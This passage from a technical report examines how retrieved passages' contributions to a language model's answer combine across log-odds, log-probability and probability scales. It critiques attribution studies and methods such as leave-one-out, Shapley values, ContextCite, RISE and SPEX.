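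Methods differ in which scale they use. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to cite better by rewarding citations whose removal lowers the log-probability of a statement and whose text alone keeps it high. In their own method, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit scores in log-odds, measure the loss from removing the top passages in log-probability, and compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS) against probabilities. The choice of scale does not affect the LDS, because it is a rank correlation and all three scales rank the ablations in the same order. For the same reason, we cannot tell from a high LDS which scale the contributions add up on.

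### Long answers

The difference between the two logarithmic scales depends on p alone:

log-odds = log p − log(1 − p)

When p is small, the last term is close to zero. A 50-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.005, and its log-odds and log-probability differ by about 0.005. Statisticians rely on the same approximation when they read the absence of an interaction in log-odds as a sign that effects on a rare outcome multiply (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007, *Interpretation of interaction*). The choice between log-odds and log-probability therefore matters most for answers of a word or two.

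For long answers, however, taking the log-odds of the whole answer does not remove the ceiling on each token's log-probability. If an answer has 20 tokens that each behave exactly like the token in the first example, every token's log-odds are additive, but the interactions in log-probability sum to 20 times −1.52, or about −30.4. The interaction in the log-odds of the whole answer is almost the same, at −30.3, because the answer is improbable even with both passages present, and log-odds nearly equal log-probability when the probability is low. In plain probability, the answer falls from 0.079 to nearly zero when either passage is removed, so the two passages look purely synergistic.

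Summing the tokens' log-odds would give an interaction of zero in this example. But this sum is not the log-odds of any event, and tokens that are almost certain in every context can dominate it.

Complementary passages pose the opposite problem. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first passage raises the first token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the second passage does the same for the second token. The answer's probability is then 0.81 with both passages, 0.09 with either one alone and 0.01 with neither. The passages' effects add up in log-probability, but in log-odds they have an interaction of +1.48. Log-odds therefore suit passages that give independent evidence for the same token, while log-probability suits passages that support different tokens. A real answer is likely to draw on both kinds of passage.

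Averaging over tokens instead of summing makes no real difference for a fixed answer, but it matters when comparing answers of different lengths. With averaging, a passage that determines one token out of 50 gets a fiftieth of the score it would get in a one-token answer. Both sums and averages can hide interactions when a redundant effect on one token cancels a synergistic effect on another.

### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

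Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades because they measure responses to study memory or attention, which they cannot observe. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined an experiment in which people forget faster under one condition than another, as measured by the proportion of correct responses. He drew four curves that might relate this proportion to the quality of the stored information. The difference in forgetting remained with two of the curves, vanished with the third and reversed with the fourth.

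Statisticians call an interaction removable if some strictly increasing change of scale makes the effects add up. For two passages, the interaction is removable exactly when each passage's effect has the same direction (up, down or none) whether or not the other passage is present. In the first example, each passage always raises the answer's probability, so the interactions in probability and log-probability are removable, and measuring the effects in log-odds removes them.

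If v(both) = v(first only) = v(second only), and all three exceed v(neither), no rescaling helps. For any strictly increasing function f, the interaction on the new scale is

f(v(both)) − 2f(v(both)) + f(v(neither)) = f(v(neither)) − f(v(both)) < 0

Exact duplicates are therefore redundant on every scale. By the same argument, passages that have no effect separately but raise v together are synergistic on every scale.

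Changing the scale also cannot remove an interaction in which a passage's effect changes direction. Suppose one passage states that a committee voted yes, and a second states that the first printed every yes as no and every no as yes. The first passage raises the probability of the answer "yes" on its own but lowers it when the second is present.

Exact equality is rare in practice. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call cases that depend on it "borderline nonremovable", and caution that small differences are hard to detect when performance is near a ceiling. Failing to find a difference there is weak evidence that none exists. They classified 66 significant interactions from a year's articles in one psychology journal, and in only four did an effect clearly change direction.

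A language model's log-probabilities are precise enough that two contexts will seldom give exactly the same value. In the report's first, invented example, the log-probability was −0.2 with both copies of the passage and −0.3 with one, so a change of scale can technically remove the interaction. But the new scale has to treat a rise in probability from 0.74 to 0.82 as equal to a rise from 0.007 to 0.74. Berrington de González and Cox warn against achieving additivity on a scale that is hard to interpret, and this scale would have no purpose except to make the contributions add up. They also warn against accepting only reversals as evidence of interaction, because that would dismiss many important interactions. For near-duplicates, how extreme the rescaling must be is more informative than whether a suitable rescaling exists.

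Some conclusions carry over from one scale to another. Loftus shows that if the measured quantity is a flattening function of the underlying one, an interaction whose gaps widen towards higher measured values has the same sign on the underlying scale. Log-probability is a flattening function of log-odds. So if each passage always raises the answer's probability, synergy in log-probability implies synergy in log-odds, and redundancy in log-odds implies redundancy in log-probability. The reverse inferences can fail. In the two-step example from the first section, the interaction is +3.8 in log-probability and +5.5 in log-odds. For the duplicates, it is −4.6 in log-probability and −5.6 in log-odds.

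With three or more passages, the same change of scale has to work in every context, which permits a stricter test. Suppose passage 1 alone gives the answer a probability of 0.6 and passage 2 alone gives 0.3. With passage 3 added, passage 1 gives 0.62 and passage 2 gives 0.8, perhaps because passage 3 repeats most of passage 1. For the contributions to add up on any scale, passage 1 would have to contribute more than passage 2 in the first comparison and less in the second. No scale can do both, even if each pair's interaction could be removed separately. The test relies only on a change in rank, so it doesn't require showing that two values are exactly equal. Loftus describes a related check, called double cancellation, for experiments whose factors have three or more levels.

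Geneticists have tried to estimate the right scale from data. The combined effect of several mutations on an organism often differs from the sum of their separate effects, and Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, asked how much of this difference came from a poor choice of scale. Five of the seven datasets they examined had a nonlinear scale. After they corrected for it, significant interactions among several mutations remained in all seven. One could do the same with ablations by fitting a weight for each passage, together with an increasing curve that maps the summed weights of the included passages to v. Any error left over, beyond noise, would come from interactions that no change of scale removes.

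### What a study has to report

A study that claims contributions do not add up should report the scale it used, how it combined the tokens, and how long the answers were. Domingue et al. (2022) warn that a mismatch between an outcome's scale and the statistical model can produce spurious interactions. The simplest safeguard is to publish v for all four contexts of each pair of passages, instead of the interaction alone. Readers can then convert a whole-answer log-probability to the other two scales, look for a ceiling, and check whether any effect changes direction. If the answers are long, readers also need token-level values, because the total hides ceilings on individual tokens.

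The logarithm of an average probability is not the average of the log-probabilities, so a study that pools questions should compute the interaction for each question before averaging, and report the spread across questions. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis under several plausible transformations, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* likewise advises computing several metrics. A claim of redundancy or synergy is much easier to defend if the interaction has the same sign on all three scales.

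When the sign of the interaction differs between scales, the choice of scale has to depend on the purpose of the study. Berrington de González and Cox discuss data in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. That is far below the 221 expected if the risks multiplied, and fairly close to the 30.9 expected if the added risks summed. The researchers had a reason to prefer the additive scale because they wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking, which depends on the number of extra cancers. A study of passages can justify its scale in the same way, by stating whether its scores are meant to predict changes in the model's answers or to describe how the model combines evidence.

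## Experiments with duplicate, complementary and two-step passages

Nematov and colleagues invented 60 test cases and built a known relation between passages into each, because retrieved passages are not labelled with how they relate to each other. Twenty cases are about duplicates, 20 about complementary passages and 20 about two-step questions. The researchers drafted the cases with chatbots and checked them by hand. Each prompt has ten documents, and only two of them (A and B) help answer the question. They put each question to Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, once with A first and once with B first. They then scored the documents by leave-one-out, by exact Shapley values and by four methods that need less computation.

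A little algebra helps in reading the results. If the other eight documents have no effect, then

score(A) − score(B) = v(A only) − v(B only)

This holds for leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and Banzhaf values because each method gives A and B the same share of their interaction, which cancels in the difference. The gap between the two scores therefore shows which document better supports the answer on its own, but not whether the two are duplicates, complements or steps in a chain.

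### The order of duplicates

In one of the duplicate cases, the question is how people traditionally greet each other in Blimpton. Both documents describe touching elbows and saying "Flurp be with you", in slightly different words. Whichever document came first got the higher score, which Nematov and colleagues call a position bias.

The model's answers suggest that the gap may instead come from copying. With A first, Mistral used A's phrase, "touching elbows while saying". With B first, it used B's wording, "the elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by the standard phrase". Since the researchers generated a new answer for each order, swapping the documents also changed the string whose probability v measures. A document that the model copied will make that string more probable than a document that states the same fact differently. The gap may therefore be accurate, with a document's position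 affecting its score only through the answer's wording.

One could separate the two explanations by swapping the documents while keeping the answer fixed. If the higher score stays with the document whose wording the answer shares, wording explains the gap, but if it moves to whichever document is first, position has its own effect.

Copying can make duplicates look very unequal. Suppose v is −12 with neither document, −1 with only the copied one, −3 with only the other and −0.8 with both. The interaction is −8.8, so the pair is highly redundant. The Shapley values are 6.6 for the copied document and 4.6 for the other, and the leave-one-out scores are 2.2 and 0.2. The documents differ by 2.0 on both measures, but a reader of the leave-one-out scores might conclude that the copied document matters eleven times as much.

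### What copies do to the answer

Adding a copy of a passage can change every passage's score while barely affecting the answer. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on answers in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, using FictionalQA, a dataset of 1,500 documents about 100 made-up events. The documents come in five genres: news, social media, corporate, encyclopedia and blog. Because the facts are fictional, the four models tested (1 to 12 billion parameters) answered at most 4% of the questions correctly without a document.

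For each of 1,900 questions, the researchers started from one document that was enough for a stronger model, GPT-4o, to answer correctly. They then gave the smaller models up to five exact copies of it, up to five paraphrases of it, or up to five documents from different genres that each supported the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered the following shares of the questions correctly:

| Documents in the prompt | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Different genres |
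|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.669 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.695 | 0.808 |
| 3 | 0.723 | 0.703 | 0.838 |
| 5 | 0.721 | 0.716 | 0.878 |

Copies hardly mattered for the other models either. The largest change in accuracy was a gain of 0.037, for the smallest model.

Ross and colleagues did not compute attribution scores, but their accuracies can serve as a value function. When the prompt has one document, removing it costs 0.726 − 0.021 = 0.705. When it has two copies, removing one takes accuracy from 0.719 to 0.726, so the leave-one-out score is −0.007. A second copy thus wipes out the document's score, although the model answers about as well as before. The interaction between the copies is

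0.719 − 0.726 − 0.726 + 0.021 = −0.712

which is close to the idealised case of duplicates, where the interaction is minus the full gain. These figures measure correctness instead of the log-probability of the model's original answer, and they average over many questions.

By the same reasoning, documents from different genres are also largely redundant. The first one raises accuracy by 0.705, and the next four together add only 0.152. Part of this difference arises because accuracy cannot exceed 1, but if we convert the averages to log-odds, the first document still adds 4.8 and the other four together add 1.0. When a question has a short factual answer, even independently written documents can be mostly interchangeable.

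The extra 0.152 is still a benefit that copies do not provide, and Ross and colleagues attribute it to the variety of genres. To rule out that an added document simply gave the answer in a more convenient form, they repeated the test on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's exact words or a close variant. Accuracy rose from 0.417 with one document to 0.647 with five genres, but only to 0.429 with five copies.

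This rules out word matching as the explanation, but one document can still state a fact more clearly than another without using the reference answer's words. With a single document, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.846 on encyclopedia entries and 0.619 on social media posts. A mixed set is more likely to include a type of document on which the model scores well, so variety may help mainly by providing a better single source.

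Five paraphrases together score higher than one, though no higher than the original document. A single paraphrase scores 0.669, well below the original's 0.726, and five recover most of that loss. Perhaps each paraphrase dropped or blurred different details, which would make them partly complementary.

Ross and colleagues cite *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) as evidence that copies shift attribution. Jain and Vedam gave the model Qwen-3 8B five retrieved passages for each of 200 HotpotQA questions and asked it to list the passages it had used. Adding a second copy of one passage left the share of correct answers unchanged at 0.585. Jain and Vedam also computed a score between 0 and 1 that combines changes in the listed passages, the answer and the model's stated confidence. It averaged 0.074 after duplication, which they report as significantly different from zero.

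That test is weak because this number cannot be negative, so any variation makes its average positive. A better baseline would be the change caused by adding an unrelated passage. The model also generates the list of passages itself, and this list may not match what an ablation would find. The accuracies from Ross and colleagues are therefore better evidence of how far a copy can alter a leave-one-out score.

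### Scoring only unique information

One response to duplication is to define a passage's score as the information that only it provides. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method of this kind called RISE. They divide the prompt into parts, such as instructions, retrieved passages and the question. For each part they define U(i), the information that part i gives about the model's output beyond what all the other parts already give. The score is that part's share of the total:

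RISE(i) = U(i) / sum of U(j) over all parts j

U(i) is a conditional mutual information. It equals the average difference between the output distribution when all parts are known and the output distribution when all parts except i are known. RISE is therefore closely related to leave-one-out, but it uses a different unit of measurement and averages over many prompts.

It also has the same weakness. Sengupta and colleagues prove that two exact duplicates both get a score of zero, because the remaining copy always provides the information. Yet in their introductory example, two people give the same directions to a café, and they want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none, whereas their formula gives neither any credit. Adding an exact copy of a part also reduces that part's score to zero, which contradicts their claim that adding a redundant part leaves the scores of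 all the original parts unchanged.

The researchers tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on reading passages from the SQuAD benchmark. They added copies, paraphrases and overlapping chunks, and compared scores only when the model's output stayed the same. The comparison methods were attention and perturbation, which scores a part by removing it. The "removal gap" below is how much more the answer's likelihood falls after removing the top-ranked parts than after removing the bottom-ranked ones.

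| | Attention | Perturbation | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting of credit over copies (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Splitting over overlapping chunks (lower is better) | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Removal gap (higher is better) | −3.15 | 3.79 | 3.79 |

Attention did better than RISE on exact copies, although Sengupta and colleagues credit RISE with the stronger suppression of redundancy. On overlapping chunks, RISE and leave-one-out have identical results to every published digit, including the spreads around the averages, so this test gives no reason to prefer RISE over leave-one-out. Both methods did better there than attention, whose top-ranked parts mattered less to the answer than its bottom-ranked ones.

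A low splitting score can also be misleading. A method that gives zero to every copy of a fact has no credit to split, but it fails to show that the answer depends on that fact. The removal gap is more informative because it tests the ranking against the model's behaviour. Its average of 3.79 came from only 30 prompts and had a spread of ±5.48, so the advantage over attention varied a great deal between prompts.

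### Complementary passages

In one of the complementary cases that Nematov and colleagues built, the question is which two functions the "Dream-Weaver's Loom" performs. Document A describes how it turns dreams into tapestries, and document B describes how it embeds memories in cloth. All the methods identified both documents as important, but the scores resembled those for duplicates, with one document scoring high and the other slightly lower. The researchers conclude that utility values alone cannot distinguish complementary documents from duplicates.

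This is true of a single score per document, but not of the value function, which the researchers had already measured for all 1,024 subsets to compute exact Shapley values. The interaction is close to zero for complements and strongly negative for duplicates, so the four values of v for the pair are enough to tell the two relations apart.

The loom is also an awkward example of complementarity. In both orders, Mistral's published answer is that the loom "performs two functions", without naming either. The probability of that sentence depends little on what the documents say about tapestries or memories. Yet an automatic judge gave Mistral a perfect score on the complementary cases, so either the published answer is incomplete or the judge was lenient.

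A second problem with document B is that it begins with "It also has the ability" and never names the loom. B depends partly on A, because someone who saw only B would not know what "it" was. A cleaner test would use two self-contained documents and an answer that states both facts. Nematov and colleagues publish one case each for duplicates and complementary passages and judge the pattern from charts, so we cannot tell how uniform the scores were over the 20 cases.

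### Why the linking passage scores low

The evidence on two-step questions is broader, covering 20 cases and three models. In the published case, the question asks for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. Document A identifies that actor as Lyra Vael, and document B gives Lyra Vael's salary as about 50 million credits per project. Nematov and colleagues expected both documents to score high, since the question requires both. But every method scored B, which states the answer, well above A, which provides the link. Swapping the documents made no difference, and B had the higher average across the 20 cases in all three models.

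The following invented values show how this can happen:

| Context | v |
|---|---|
| Neither document | −8.0 |
| Linking document only | −7.5 |
| Answer document only | −2.0 |
| Both documents | −0.5 |

The linking document adds 0.5 to an empty context and 1.5 when the answer document is present, so its Shapley value is 1.0. The answer document adds 6.0 to an empty context and 7.0 when the linking document is present, so its Shapley value is 6.5. The interaction is +1.0, so the documents are only mildly synergistic, and most of the value comes from the answer document alone.

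The researchers define synergy as a case in which neither document is useful without the other. Each document alone would then leave v at its baseline, and the two Shapley values would be equal. The unequal scores are therefore evidence that the constructed cases do not meet this definition. A person may need document A to be sure who the most popular actor is, but a model that sees one actor and one salary can guess. None of the documents published for the Aethelon case mentions a rival actor's salary. Mistral's answer also repeats most of document B word for word, so B makes a long string of tokens probable, while A mainly affects the choice of name.

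Adding rival actors would increase the link's contribution, but only modestly. Suppose that without the link, a model divides its probability equally among the salaries of m actors, all given in the prompt. The link identifies the right actor and so raises the log-probability of the correct answer by log m, which is 0.7 for two actors and 2.3 for ten. Supplying an arbitrary salary figure and the phrasing around it can easily raise the log-probability by more than that.

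Whether the low score is a mistake depends on what it is used for. It may accurately measure how much the document raised the probability of these exact words. But someone checking whether the answer is justified needs the link as much as the salary. In the invented case, removing the link cuts the answer's probability from 0.61 to 0.14, even though its Shapley value is less than a sixth of the other document's.

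Passages may even look redundant on real two-step questions. Jain and Vedam tested 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found at least two of the passages that the benchmark lists as necessary. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing one passage lowered F1 by 0.205, and removing the other lowered it by 0.186. Removing both lowered it by 0.493, which is 0.102 more than the sum of the single effects. For removals, such an excess indicates redundancy, although Jain and Vedam call it synergy.

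For seven of the 51 questions, removing either passage alone did not harm the answer, but removing both did. The answer to one of these questions is a book series that two retrieved articles describe. Qwen-3 could identify the series from either article, but it named a different series when both were missing. A benchmark may therefore classify a question as requiring two passages even though the model needs only one of them.

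Substitution explains only part of the average excess. Removing both passages lowered F1 by only 0.046 more, on average, than the more damaging single removal. Together with the other averages, this implies that the less damaging removal raised F1 by 0.056 on average. So just over half of the excess comes from passages that lowered F1 while the other passage was present. This is also an interaction, but those passages were distractions, not substitutes. F1 on short answers also changes in large jumps, so passages can look redundant even when their contributions to the log-odds add up.

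### Finding the documents that matter most together

The constructed cases each isolate one relation, while retrieved documents usually have several at once. Nematov and colleagues therefore also used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark based on real Google searches, with ten documents for each question. Five were relevant, four were on the right topic but unhelpful, and one was unrelated. For every k from 2 to 5, the researchers removed every possible set of k documents and found the set whose removal lowered the log-probability of the answer most. For k = 5, they tested 252 sets per question.

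They then checked what share of those k documents each method had ranked in its own top k. If v were additive, this share would be 1 for leave-one-out, because the most damaging set would be the k documents with the highest individual scores. The table gives the range of shares across three models, Qwen 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B, next to the share expected from random choice.

| k | Random choice | Leave-one-out | Exact Shapley |
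|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.73–0.80 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.70–0.78 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.73–0.78 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59–0.61 | 0.74–0.78 |

Leave-one-out found only a little over half of the documents. Its advantage over random choice shrinks as k grows, because random choice improves steadily while leave-one-out's performance looks stable. Averaged over the three models, leave-one-out covers half the distance between chance and a perfect score at k = 2, but only a fifth at k = 5. Shapley values cover 72% and 53%, respectively.

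Redundancy is a plausible reason for the difference. With five relevant documents per question, several probably contain the same fact, and documents that repeat a fact have leave-one-out scores near zero but positive Shapley values. But the researchers did not label how the documents for these questions relate to each other, so this explanation is untested.

Exact Shapley values use the values of all 1,024 subsets, but they still missed between a fifth and nearly a third of the documents because compressing those values into ten scores loses information. A linear surrogate of the kind Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, fitted to only 100 subsets, performed about as well, at 0.73 to 0.82, so most of the computation behind exact Shapley values brought no benefit for this task.

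On BioASQ, a benchmark of biomedical questions, leave-one-out found 65–76% of the documents and Shapley values found 78–82%. The gap is narrower there, so how badly leave-one-out performs depends on the document collection as well as the method.

These percentages do not show how much the missed documents matter. If two documents are almost equally important and a small interaction reverses their order, a method that picks the wrong one loses credit, even though removing its choice might lower v nearly as much. Reporting what fraction of the largest possible drop each method's chosen set achieves would help. The three models are also small, the number of questions is modest, and the published tables give no margins of error. Shapley values still outperform leave-one-out for every model, on both benchmarks and at every k.

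### Two cues in one conversation

Researchers can make the same four-context comparison with parts of a prompt other than passages. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote conversations in which a user hints at their race, gender or age, for example by mentioning Kwanzaa, and then asks for five film recommendations. A mixed conversation has two hints about one attribute and two about another. In each of the two matching single-attribute conversations, neutral remarks replace one pair of hints, and in the neutral conversation they replace both pairs.

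To measure how far the hints moved the recommendations, the researchers turned the plot summaries of the five films into a vector and calculated one minus its cosine similarity to the vector for the neutral conversation. This measure is zero when the vectors point in the same direction. In the three models for which they give details, the mixed hints moved the recommendations 28–38% less than the sum of the two separate shifts. When they fitted a line predicting the mixed shift from that sum, its slope was between 0.39 and 0.49, compared with the slope of 1 that exact addition would give.

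This measure records the size of a shift but not its direction, so a sum that overshoots the combined shift does not show that the hints interact. Distances can behave the same way even when the movements themselves add up exactly. Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north ends up 5 km from the start, not 7.

One minus the cosine similarity behaves slightly differently because it equals half the squared distance between two vectors of length one. Squared distances add when small shifts are at right angles, just as 9 and 16 make 25 in a right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. The combined value is larger than the sum if the shifts point in similar directions and smaller if they partly oppose each other. The choice of measure can therefore distort the result in either direction.

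Random variation always makes the sum too large. Any change in a conversation, even an irrelevant one, may alter a few of the recommended films. Let f be the average shift that results from such changes, and suppose that the hints themselves contribute exactly a and b on this measure. The separate shifts are then a + f and b + f, with a sum of a + b + 2f, while the mixed shift is a + b + f. The sum counts the random part twice, which produces a relative shortfall of

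f / (a + b + 2f)

This is zero if there is no random variation, and 50% if the hints have no effect. The reported shortfall of 28–38% would arise without any interaction if f made up 56–76% of the average single-attribute shift. Yan and colleagues used a baseline from neutral conversations to test whether single hints had an effect, but they did not subtract a baseline from the sum. Random variation in the separate shifts would also flatten the fitted line.

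They ran a stricter test with a measure that can rise or fall. GPT-4o labelled each film by the group it is associated with, and the researchers calculated the share of films with a label for race, gender or age. From this share they computed the interaction I, using the mixed, single-attribute and neutral conversations as the four contexts. For the first attribute's labels, none of 90 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, and the average interaction was −0.0007. For the second attribute's labels, three of 90 were significant, all in Mistral-7B. On this measure, the effects of the hints nearly add up on average.

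Almost no results are significant, but this is weaker evidence about individual cases. Each comparison uses about 50 conversations, and each answer has five films, so the share for an answer changes in steps of 0.2. The test could therefore easily miss a modest interaction. Positive and negative interactions can also cancel out in the average.

A separate test checked whether the effect of changing a hint about one attribute depended on the hint about the other. Of 405 comparisons, 12 showed a significant interaction. In Llama-3-8B, hinting that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of films with a race label by 0.26 when the other hints suggested a woman, but by only 0.10 when they suggested a man.

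Yan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They approximated the change from mixed hints with a weighted sum of the changes from each pair separately. Even with the best weights for each conversation, the sum left about 30–42% of the size of the change from mixed hints unexplained. On average, the weights were below 1, the value that exact addition requires.

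## Random removals on benchmark questions: how well an additive model fits

The constructed cases contain related passages by design, so they don't show how often passages interact in ordinary prompts. To find out, researchers remove random sets of passages from benchmark prompts and check how well a weighted sum predicts the result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, whose attribution method depends on additivity, make the strongest case for it.

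### Fitting a weighted sum

Their method, ContextCite, has four steps:

1. Split the context into sentences and let the model answer from all of them.
2. Draw a random subset that keeps each sentence with probability one half, run the model on it, and record the probability of the original answer. Repeat this a few dozen times.
3. Convert the probabilities to log-odds.
4. Fit a baseline b and a weight wᵢ for each sentence, so that b plus the weights of the sentences kept is close to the measured log-odds.

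The result is a linear surrogate, and its weights are the attribution scores. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, minimises

(1/2N) · sum over the N subsets of (log-odds − b − sum of wᵢ over the sentences kept)² + λ · sum of |wᵢ|

The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, which is why the method needs so few runs. The Antarctica example from the first section has 98 sentences, and an ordinary fit could not determine 98 weights and a baseline from 32 measurements. LASSO can if only a few sentences matter, because the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. The measured log-odds in that example fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the two important sentences, close to the values a weighted sum would give.

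To check that few sentences usually matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed each sentence separately and counted it as relevant if the probability of the statement changed by at least a factor of two. Most statements had only a handful of relevant sentences, but this count can miss sentences that duplicate each other, because removing one leaves the other in place.

The main evaluation used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA (contexts averaging 42 sentences), TyDi QA, which asks questions about a whole Wikipedia article (166 sentences), and CNN DailyMail, which asks for a summary of a news article (32 sentences). The researchers computed scores separately for each sentence of the answer, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out scores and with scores from attention, gradients and text similarity.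 One test measured the drop in log-probability after removing the one, three or five top-scoring context sentences, and the other was the linear datamodeling score. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative on both tests. It also beat them in a smaller trial with Llama-3-70B.

This is good evidence that a weighted sum is useful, but the comparison with leave-one-out scores is also evidence against exact additivity. If effects were exactly additive, leave-one-out scores would always identify the sentences whose removal does the most damage, so ContextCite can do better on that test only when sentences interact. Nematov and colleagues saw the same pattern with whole documents. Fitting the sum to many subsets averages a passage's effect over different contexts, which helps most when the effect depends on the context.

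One randomly chosen example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues contains both complementary and duplicate sentences. Llama-3-70B summarised an article about a betting firm, and one sentence of its summary mentions the firm's deals with two football clubs, its suspended licence and its offline website. The article's first sentence about the deals scores 26.3, the one about the suspension 20.8 and the one about the website 8.0. A later sentence announcing the same deals scores 11.0, possibly lower because it shortens one club's name to "West Brom" while the summary uses the full name. According to these scores, deleting the first announcement would lower the log-odds by 26.3, but the actual loss could be much smaller because the second announcement would still be there.

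ContextCite's predictions were less accurate when the sources were single words instead of sentences. This test used DROP, a benchmark whose questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a paragraph, and ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives on it. The researchers suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

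### What the linear datamodeling score can miss

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a set of scores predicts new ablations. The investigator draws random subsets S₁ to Sₘ, adds up the scores of the passages in each, and computes

LDS = rank correlation between the predicted sums and the measured values v(S₁), …, v(Sₘ)

An LDS of 1 means that the scores put all the subsets in the right order. It does not mean that the predicted differences have the right size. The two numerical examples from the first section show how wide the gap can be:

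| | Duplicates: measured v | Duplicates: additive fit | Two-step: measured v | Two-step: additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both passages | −0.2 | 0.95 | −0.2 | −1.15 |
| Either one alone | −0.3 | −1.45 | −4.5 | −3.55 |
| Neither | −5.0 | −3.85 | −5.0 | −5.95 |

Both fits order the four subsets correctly, so both have an LDS of 1, but the best additive model explains only 69% of the variance for the duplicates and 76% for the two-step question. It gives every passage a weight of 2.4 in both examples, even though removing a single passage has very different effects in each. For the duplicates, it also predicts a log-probability above zero, which is impossible.

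The perfect LDS for the duplicates depends on a difference of 0.1 between having both copies and having one. If those values were equal, the LDS would fall to 0.82, although the share of variance explained would barely change. The LDS can therefore be high even when the predicted sizes are far off, and it can drop substantially when a negligible difference in value changes the ranking.

A better measure of additivity is R², the share of the variance in v that the fitted model explains:

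R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of v from its mean)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average. Kang and colleagues call this measure faithfulness and use it to compare additive models with models that include interactions.

### Searching for interactions with a Fourier expansion

Their method, SPEX, adds terms for sets of passages to the weighted sum. The Möbius coefficients from the second section would be one way to do this, but Kang and colleagues report that their own earlier algorithm for finding them fails in practice because it amplifies noise. SPEX uses a Fourier expansion instead:

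v(S) = sum over all sets T of F(T) · (−1)^(number of members of T that are in S)

Each term changes sign whenever one member of T enters or leaves the prompt. The coefficients are averages over all 2ⁿ subsets:

F(T) = average over all subsets S of v(S) · (−1)^(number of members of T that are in S)

For a single passage, F is minus half its Banzhaf value. For a pair, F is a quarter of their interaction I, averaged over all subsets of the other passages.

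The main advantage of this expansion is that the variance of v over random subsets splits into separate parts:

variance of v = sum of F(T)² over all non-empty sets T

The best additive model explains the variance that comes from single passages, and interactions account for the rest. For the pair of duplicates above, the two single passages contribute 1.2² each, or 2.88 in total, and their interaction contributes 1.15², or 1.32. The additive share is 2.88 out of a total of 4.20, which gives the 69%.

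With 100 sentences there are about 10³⁰ coefficients, so SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that most of these belong to small sets. It finds them with a technique from telecommunications. SPEX first runs the model on 256 subsets, chosen so that a Fourier transform of the results gives 256 totals. Each total is the sum of the coefficients F(T) over a different group of sets. If large coefficients are rare, most totals contain at most one of them.

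SPEX next identifies the set behind each total by repeating the runs with some passages switched from present to absent or from absent to present. This reverses the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the switched passages and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so the pattern of signs over many repetitions identifies T. SPEX chooses the switches with an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy channels, so it can still identify the set when small coefficients have corrupted some of the signs. The procedure uses three different groupings of the sets. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other totals that contain it, which may expose further coefficients, and continues until it finds no more.

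Large groups of duplicates or synergistic passages violate the assumption. If any one of k copies is worth G and the rest add nothing more, every non-empty set of copies has a coefficient of −G/2ᵏ. Ten copies produce 1,023 equally small coefficients, for sets of every size from one to ten. Two or three copies produce only a few coefficients, so they cause no difficulty.

### How much the interactions explain

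Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with Llama-3.2-3B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, with sentences as inputs, and 100 from DROP, with words as inputs. They replaced removed inputs with a placeholder token and measured R² on 10,000 random subsets per question. The table gives the average R² values and the numbers of runs, which are the published budgets for inputs of that size.

| Benchmark and number of inputs | Best additive fit | Fit with all pairs | SPEX | Model runs per question |
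|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 16,128–21,504 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 21,504 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 21,504–27,648 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.53 | not computed | 0.63 | 27,648–31,488 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 21,504–27,648 |
| DROP, 128–255 | 0.43 | not computed | 0.67 | 31,488–35,328 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.44 | not computed | 0.48 | 35,328–39,168 |

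With so many runs, the additive fits should be close to the best possible, so the variance they leave unexplained comes mostly from interactions. On HotpotQA, interactions account for about half of the variance or more. This is compatible with the good results for ContextCite. An R² of 0.53 leaves 47% of the variance unexplained, but it corresponds to a correlation of 0.73 between predicted and measured values, which most people would call high.

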